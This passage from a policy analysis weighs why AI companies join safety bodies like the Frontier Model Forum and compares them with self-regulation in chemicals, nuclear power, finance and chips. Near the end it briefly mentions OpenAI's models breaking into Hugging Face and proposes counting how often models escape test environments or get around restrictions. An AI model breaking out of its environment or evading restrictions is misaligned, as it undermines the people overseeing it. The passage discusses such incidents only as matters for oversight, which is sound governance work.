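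In the Mechanical Turk experiment, workers who took the charity programme as a sign that the employer treated its staff well asked for less money. Once Burbano controlled for that belief, feeling good about the programme had no clear relationship with pay demands. These are only correlations, but they suggest that even a selfish worker might respond to such a programme. An AI researcher might similarly take membership of a safety consortium as a sign that managers will listen to safety staff, or keep promises to give them computing power for their research.

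### Investors

Shareholders have sometimes reacted badly when companies joined voluntary programmes. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011), in *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, studied 117 announcements by American companies between 1993 and 2008. In 74, a company joined Climate Leaders, a government programme whose members set targets for cutting greenhouse gases. In another 23, a company announced its target, and in the remaining 20, a company joined Ceres, a network whose members endorse ten broad environmental principles.

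To separate the effect of an announcement from ordinary market movements, they calculated an abnormal return for each day:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β describe how the company's shares had moved with the market over roughly the previous year. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises 1%, the shares should rise 1.2%. If they rise only 0.2%, the abnormal return is −1.0%. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn added up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after.

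Companies lost about 1.0% of their value when they announced that they were joining Climate Leaders, and another 1.1% when they announced an emissions target. Excluding the financial crisis of autumn 2008, shares fell after 39 of the membership announcements and rose after 19, and the average loss was about $3 billion. Joining Ceres had no detectable effect. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn suggest that investors expected the emissions targets to be expensive but couldn't tell what Ceres's general principles would cost, if anything.

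The FMF is more like Ceres, since it asks members for published guidelines and review processes and sets no numerical targets. Investors would probably be indifferent to a company joining it, but a promise to delay models by 60 to 90 days could well lower the company's share price.

Joining Climate Leaders cost companies' shareholders money. The companies that joined tended to have rules that limited shareholders' rights, which gave managers more freedom, or to have faced shareholder resolutions about climate change. A company can evidently join a programme because its managers believe in it or because activists press them to, even when most investors disapprove. Managers at Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have similar freedom because the founders hold shares with extra votes.

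It would be nearly impossible to repeat this study for the FMF. Microsoft and Alphabet reported quarterly results the evening before the founders announced the FMF in July 2023, and Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn discarded announcements that coincided with such news. Anthropic and OpenAI were not publicly traded. That leaves Amazon and Meta, which joined on the same day in May 2024. Even if membership were worth $100 million to a company valued at $2 trillion, its shares would rise by only 0.005%, too little to distinguish from normal trading.

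Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company presented itself to investors as careful. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its president, Daniela Amodei, spoke at the Nasdaq about its "safety-first" culture, and that the company warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of candour, because companies that sell shares must disclose serious risks and can be sued if they don't.

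Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Neither figure shows what investors would pay for a reputation for safety, because they were also buying a share of a fast-growing business. They may even have valued a lack of caution. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages.

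### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter to the US government (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The number of signatories later reached 1,171. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) linked the letter to OpenAI's recent security incident, the break-in at Hugging Face.

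In their letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees asked the government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate pause. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow frontier development as a whole.

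OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had belonged to the FMF for at least two years by then. Many of their own employees evidently thought that existing cooperation, including the FMF, could not do what might soon be necessary. The FMF never claimed to control the pace of development, and antitrust law might prevent it from doing so, but an employee with this worry would still get little comfort from the company's membership.

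The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and one of Anthropic's founders, Jared Kaplan, so the letter wasn't a revolt against management. Signing a request that senior colleagues support doesn't take much courage. Most employees of these companies still didn't sign, and Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 staff.

The letter offers some support for the talent motive. John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate "voluntarily, even before the USG gets involved". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have begun talking about the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) within weeks. If they hoped to satisfy people like Schulman, they had a reason to create a stronger body than the FMF. They already had other reasons to talk, so the letter may have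 made little difference.

### Resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes his announcement on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had 104 million views by the next day.

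Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger stayed at the company. Well-informed people can therefore agree about a company's conduct but disagree about whether to work there, perhaps because some think they can do more good from inside.

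By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to *Digital Market Reports*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice makes no exception for companies that belong to safety bodies.

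Robinson's complaint is especially relevant to reputation because his job was to explain OpenAI's safety work to outsiders. But a few resignations show little about what thousands of employees think. Those who are content don't post about it, and nobody seems to have published figures on how many people followed Bengio's advice or turned down a job because of it.

Moves between companies may be better evidence. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within two weeks. Schulman made the same move that August, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. Both men probably chose Anthropic because of what they expected each company to do. Membership of safety bodies can't explain their preference, because OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the same ones.

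Anthropic's early history supports this view. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan describes, and the FMF was founded two years after the company. A reputation for safety clearly helped Anthropic hire people, but the company didn't get that reputation by joining a consortium.

### The statement against Anthropic

That reputation came under attack the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a public statement whose signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the signatories accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about its dangers, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They also say it "uses safety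 branding to court investors, employees, and the public".

A company seeking reputation and talent would want to impress those three audiences, so the signatories are in effect accusing Anthropic of both motives, though they offer no evidence from inside the company. In its reply to Nolan, Anthropic partly accepted the description. A spokesperson said the company wanted to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". If so, Anthropic gains little from belonging to a body that its main competitors have also joined, but could benefit from conduct they don't match.

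Some signatories want AI development to stop, while another, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Others represent authors or promote open-source software, and may have different complaints about Anthropic. The list is therefore poor evidence of public opinion, but it does show that a wide range of informed people no longer accept the company's description of itself.

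One of the signatories, Max Tegmark, chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose July 2026 index ranked Anthropic first. His signature is consistent with that ranking, because the safest company in a dangerous industry can still be unsafe. But it is bad news for a company that hopes to gain by being more careful than its rivals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

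A good reputation may even have made Anthropic a more attractive target. Meta scored half as much on the same index and had also weakened its promises, yet nobody organised a similar statement about Meta. People don't feel misled by a company that never claimed to be unusually safe. This is a reputational risk of joining a safety body, particularly for a company that may later need to change its commitments.

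None of these critics complained about which bodies the companies belonged to, which suggests they judge conduct. But that doesn't show membership is worthless. All the companies they named belong to the FMF, so their criticism offers no comparison with a non-member, and they might have been harsher if the companies had refused to cooperate at all. A safer conclusion is that membership doesn't protect a company from people who dislike what it does.

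### How to test the talent motive

A researcher could begin by asking people who work in AI which companies belong to the FMF. If most don't know, membership can't be attracting many of them to those companies.

As a next step, a company could mention its consortium membership in half of its job offers, chosen at random, and compare how many candidates in each group accept. If 30% of candidates normally accept and mentioning membership raises this to 35%, the company would need to make about 1,400 offers with the mention and 1,400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than any frontier AI company is likely to make to safety researchers in a year.

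Researchers could get round this problem by asking people to choose between pairs of imaginary job offers that differ at random in pay, computing power, freedom to publish, the employer's safety record and its membership of a consortium. If 500 people each judged ten pairs, their 5,000 choices would be enough to estimate how much pay they would give up for each feature. Some of the imaginary employers would have to be careful companies outside the consortium and others careless companies inside it, so that researchers could tell whether people were responding to the membership or to the conduct they associate with it.

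People don't always choose in real life as they do in surveys, as Burbano notes, so the results would need checking against actual job choices. For example, someone could compare changes in hiring and departures at Amazon and Meta after they joined the FMF with changes over the same period at similar companies that stayed out. Meta's results would be hard to interpret because in 2025 it offered some researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more, which would hide any small effect of membership.

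Even if membership clearly helped a company recruit, that would not prove the company joined for that reason. Its internal discussions at the time would be much better evidence, but they are private. Job adverts are public, and a company that joined to attract researchers would probably mention its membership in them.

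## What happened when other industries regulated themselves

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is only three years old, and nobody has measured whether it makes AI safer. Chemical companies, nuclear operators, stockbrokers and chip makers set up joint bodies decades ago, so researchers have had time to see who joined and what members did afterwards.

### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry was already unpopular in the United States. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Except near the plants, people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of environmental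 and safety codes that all its members had to adopt.

Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. This supports the view that they do it to protect the industry's reputation. Michael Givel, who studied the association's confidential documents, concluded instead that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Both could be right, because an unpopular industry is easier to regulate.

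The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could count. Each year the chief executive signed the company's self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

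To find out whether the velvet glove worked, King and Lenox used the reports on toxic releases that American factories have had to file since 1987. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then gave each plant a score for each year:

relative emissions = the plant's releases − typical releases for a plant of its size and kind

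A positive score meant that a plant was dirtier than its peers. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies were more likely to belong if they were large, mostly made chemicals or had well-known names, as one would expect if such companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to belong. They may have wanted to learn from cleaner companies or to look like them.

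Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that method relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither comparison showed any benefit from membership. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half, but after 1990 progress sped up only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards companies outside it.

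Members' plants might have been harder to clean up even before they joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this selection effect, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for circumstances that would push a company to join without directly changing pollution at the plant they were studying. They give the example of Dow Chemical having to clean up a New Jersey plant because of local pressure. The clean-up makes the programme's codes cheaper for Dow to follow, so Dow is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant also becomes part of the programme. Since only membership has changed in Louisiana, a change in pollution there is probably an effect of joining.

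On this estimate, joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, enough to cancel about four years of the industry's average progress. The method may overstate the programme's harm, because a company that spends heavily in New Jersey may have less to spend in Louisiana. But King and Lenox had already described how membership could do harm by protecting a company from critics and lawsuits, which would give it less reason to clean up.

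The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Using a second method, they estimated that it prevented only 0.66 accidents, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point.

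If both results are right, members reduced accidents while polluting more. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and put the whole industry in the news, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. The pattern therefore fits companies that joined to protect themselves and their industry better than companies that joined out of concern for the public, which should have reduced pollution too.

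The association made outside certification mandatory in 2005. This seems to have made little difference, although Andrew King has written that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. A likely reason is that the auditors certified a company's management system, and a company can have excellent procedures for tracking pollution without reducing it.

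### Nuclear power

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They clearly wanted to protect themselves from each other's accidents. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain that electricity can come from other sources, so a frightened public could close every nuclear plant. A wish to head off regulation is a weaker explanation, because the industry already had a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the official inquiry into the accident called for stricter rules as well as self-policing.

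The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in 2011, studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO sent about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. Some were permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from the industry, including engineers from other companies' plants. They spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks preparing and writing up their findings. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

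Once a year, the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) showed the industry's chief executives every plant's grade in a private room. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain the poor grade on the spot. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment" in an interview for Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO. He thought it worked because chief executives are egotistical.

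INPO had to keep its reports secret so that its inspectors would write honestly. At first it sent them to the whole industry, and Rees found dozens of them so tactful that he concluded the inspectors were holding back criticism. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. The public still can't see the plants' grades, but INPO tells the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant.

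Members also had a financial reason to cooperate. They jointly owned the company that insured them against damage and lost production, and it charged less for plants with good grades. No utility had ever tried to leave INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and the oil spill commission expected the insurer to quickly discuss cancelling the utility's cover.

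People disagree about which part of this system mattered most. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits critical but private reviews and the involvement of chief executives, rather than federal authority or penalties. Rees put more weight on the NRC, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known test. INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. Letters, meetings and further inspections didn't fix them, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The owner proposed a plan for reopening, but a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned it so harshly that several of the company's leaders lost their jobs. Embarrassment alone had failed for more than two years, which supports Rees. But the NRC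 acted partly because of INPO's findings, and the industry's own panel led to the managers' removal.

American nuclear plants did become safer and more reliable. They produced less than half of their possible output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. Emergency shutdowns became rarer, and the risk of an unplanned outage fell most at the plants where it had been highest. But Taylor and Wolak also credit larger and more experienced operators, stricter federal oversight, and new pricing rules that rewarded plants for staying open. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers have no nonmembers to compare them with. The case for INPO therefore depends more on convincing accounts of its influence than on statistics.

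The system also missed some problems, and having a regulator in the background doesn't help much if it is reluctant to act. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* describes how workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found in 2002 that corrosion had made a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. NRC inspectors had drafted an order to shut the plant months earlier, but senior officials held off, partly to spare the plant's finances.

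INPO's members have since received some relief from regulation as well. The NRC lets INPO accredit the industry's training programmes, and the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer inspections, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). When self-regulation succeeds, the government can end up reducing the oversight that helped it succeed.

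### Finance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Demis Hassabis took as his model for an AI standards body, polices American stockbrokers. Firms that sell securities to the public join because they generally have to. Membership was voluntary at first. In 1938 Congress let brokers form an association under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Members could refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other, a club good that made staying out expensive. Congress made membership compulsory for most firms in 1983, and the association became FINRA in 2007 when it merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

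FINRA writes its own rules but files them with the SEC, which normally asks for public comments and can reject the rules. If FINRA's staff think a firm has broken a rule, they can bring a case before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA imposed its largest fine, $57 million, on the trading app Robinhood for failures that included misleading customers and outages that locked them out of their accounts.

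FINRA members get the right to do business and, perhaps, more trust from customers. It is hard to tell whether the public is safer, because membership is compulsory and there are no similar firms outside FINRA to compare. FINRA can ban people from the industry, but this has not removed everyone who breaks the rules. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that 44% of those who lost their jobs after misconduct found another in the industry within a year.

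Other critics point out that FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his fraud. FINRA replied that he ran the fraud through an advisory business outside its authority. Some brokers complain instead that FINRA has too much power for a private body. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't use such power without government supervision. If Congress gave an AI standards body the power to shut companies out of the market, a government agency would probably need to review those decisions too.

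In 2004 the SEC began supervising the largest investment banks through a voluntary programme that relied on the banks to assess much of their own risk. The banks had reason to join because European regulators would otherwise have demanded a say in supervising them. Bear Stearns and others then badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt their mortgage investments. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", partly because banks could leave whenever they liked.

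Banks could have policed each other as nuclear utilities did, since one bank's failure can spread to the rest. Taylor and Wolak think banks had less reason to do so because governments consider finance essential. Unlike nuclear power, banking is something the public can't do without, so even a terrible crisis was unlikely to close the industry.

### Semiconductors

In 1987, 14 leading American chip makers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, with $100 million a year from the government (Irwin and Klenow 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). They wanted to stop losing sales to foreign competitors, and they shared the cost of research on manufacturing. SEMATECH had little to do with safety, but it is useful evidence about whether joint research adds to what members do alone.

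Irwin and Klenow compared two explanations for why companies form research consortia. The first is that companies underinvest in research that rivals can easily copy, and a consortium could commit them all to doing more of it. The second is that companies are each paying for the same research, and a consortium lets them pay for it once. Total research spending should rise if the first explanation is right and fall if the second is.

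The working paper *High Tech R&D Subsidies* estimates that SEMATECH led its members to cut their combined research budgets by about $300 million a year. *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the effect as small and only marginally significant, so the exact figure is doubtful. Still, the estimate gives no sign that members did more research overall. They mainly received the same knowledge for less money. American chip makers regained market share in the early 1990s, but a trade agreement with Japan and changes in demand may explain much of that.

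Three of SEMATECH's founders, LSI Logic, Micron and Harris, left in 1992 and 1993. Some of them complained that it had turned from research on making chips to helping suppliers of chip-making equipment. Members that join for information will evidently leave if they stop getting the kind they want.

If members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) share tests for dangerous capabilities, each may spend less on designing its own. This makes the public safer only if the companies put the savings into more safety work. Duplicated work also has some value, because two teams testing the same kind of model may find different flaws.

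### How AI bodies compare

The three bodies in this table that police their members had very different powers, and the FMF most resembles Responsible Care before certification.

| Body | Who checks members | What a company loses by leaving | Government agency behind the body | Could one accident ruin all members? | Can outsiders measure the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Members assess themselves | Its place in the trade association | None that enforced the codes | Unlikely, though all suffered from Bhopal | Yes, for pollution |
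| INPO | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Possibly its insurance | The NRC, which can close a plant | Yes | Partly, through shutdowns and radiation doses |
| FINRA | FINRA examiners | The right to sell securities to the public | The SEC, which reviews rules and penalties | Unlikely | Partly, through complaints and losses |
| FMF | No outside inspectors | Warnings from other members | None that enforces its advice | Possibly, if the accident were very large | Rarely |

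Companies have reasons beyond goodwill to cooperate with INPO and FINRA. An AI company that left the FMF would lose some useful warnings but could keep selling its models. In its planned form, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would be just as easy to leave. Insurance could provide a penalty without a new law, as it did for nuclear utilities, but AI companies seem to have no jointly owned insurer that would make each of them pay for the others' accidents.

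Outside auditors would be an improvement on self-assessment, but Responsible Care is a warning that they should check more than whether a company has safety procedures. An auditor learns much more by trying to make a procedure for stopping dangerous models fail than by confirming that it exists. The Joint Commitment asks auditors to assess whether controls work as intended, which is a better test, provided that they get enough access to find out.

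The FMF has one advantage over some older bodies in that it doesn't lobby. The American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards for offshore drilling and lobbied against stricter rules. Oil executives told the commission on the 2010 spill that the institute's standards had become a "lowest common denominator" that almost any company could meet. INPO, by contrast, leaves policy to others. Separating standard-setting from lobbying removes an obvious reason to write weak standards, though it doesn't guarantee good ones.

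### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, so a company could let another company's engineer inspect its plant without losing customers to them. But AI companies compete to build more capable models. Both Google and Anthropic know that a Google engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn a great deal about its next product. The oil spill commission had a similar concern about drilling companies, whose technology varied more than reactors did.

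INPO now faces this kind of rivalry itself. Camacho reports that in April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme to build new kinds of reactor belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. INPO's Jeff Place acknowledges that new developers want to protect their designs, and INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). Place also says INPO is already working or talking with most of the leading newcomers. Many of them are years from running a reactor, so they may yet join. But if INPO struggles to recruit secretive start-ups after more than 40 years of results, a new AI body can hardly expect rivals to open their laboratories.

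Independent inspectors would reduce secrecy, but they are hard to recruit. INPO matches utilities' salaries and borrows staff from them. In 2010 it spent about $99 million to oversee 104 reactors, or nearly $1 million per reactor. An AI inspectorate could probably spend far more than that on each company, but it would still struggle to match what AI companies pay their best researchers. Borrowing staff from the companies would bring back the risk that inspectors are lenient with their employers or tell them about rivals' models.

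AI companies also have less reason to think that they will all fail together. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the government accepted a one-page pledge, and the other developers kept selling their products. Governments want AI for their economies and armies, so the industry may be closer to banking than to nuclear power. A much worse accident could change that. But the prospect of a harsher reaction would make companies police one another only if they expected it, and a company that believes AI is too important to shut down won't.

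Harm is also hard to measure. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law made factories report what they released, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies' incident reports under California's SB 53 may be too few to show whether members of a consortium are safer. INPO avoids this problem by tracking smaller failures that might lead to an accident. It aims to halve them at each station over ten years, and Place says the industry has beaten its target every year. AI companies could similarly count the times a model escapes its test environment or gets around a restriction. They would need to agree on definitions and let somebody check the counts, because otherwise the company that looked hardest for failures would seem the most dangerous.

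Even a good count would leave out the developers that don't join. Outsiders aren't always worse, since companies outside Responsible Care cleaned up faster than its members did. But every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, and the NRC licenses the plants regardless of membership, whereas a company can publish its model's weights without joining any AI safety body. INPO could put pressure on Peach Bottom because the plant had one owner and the NRC could shut it down, but nobody can shut down a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.
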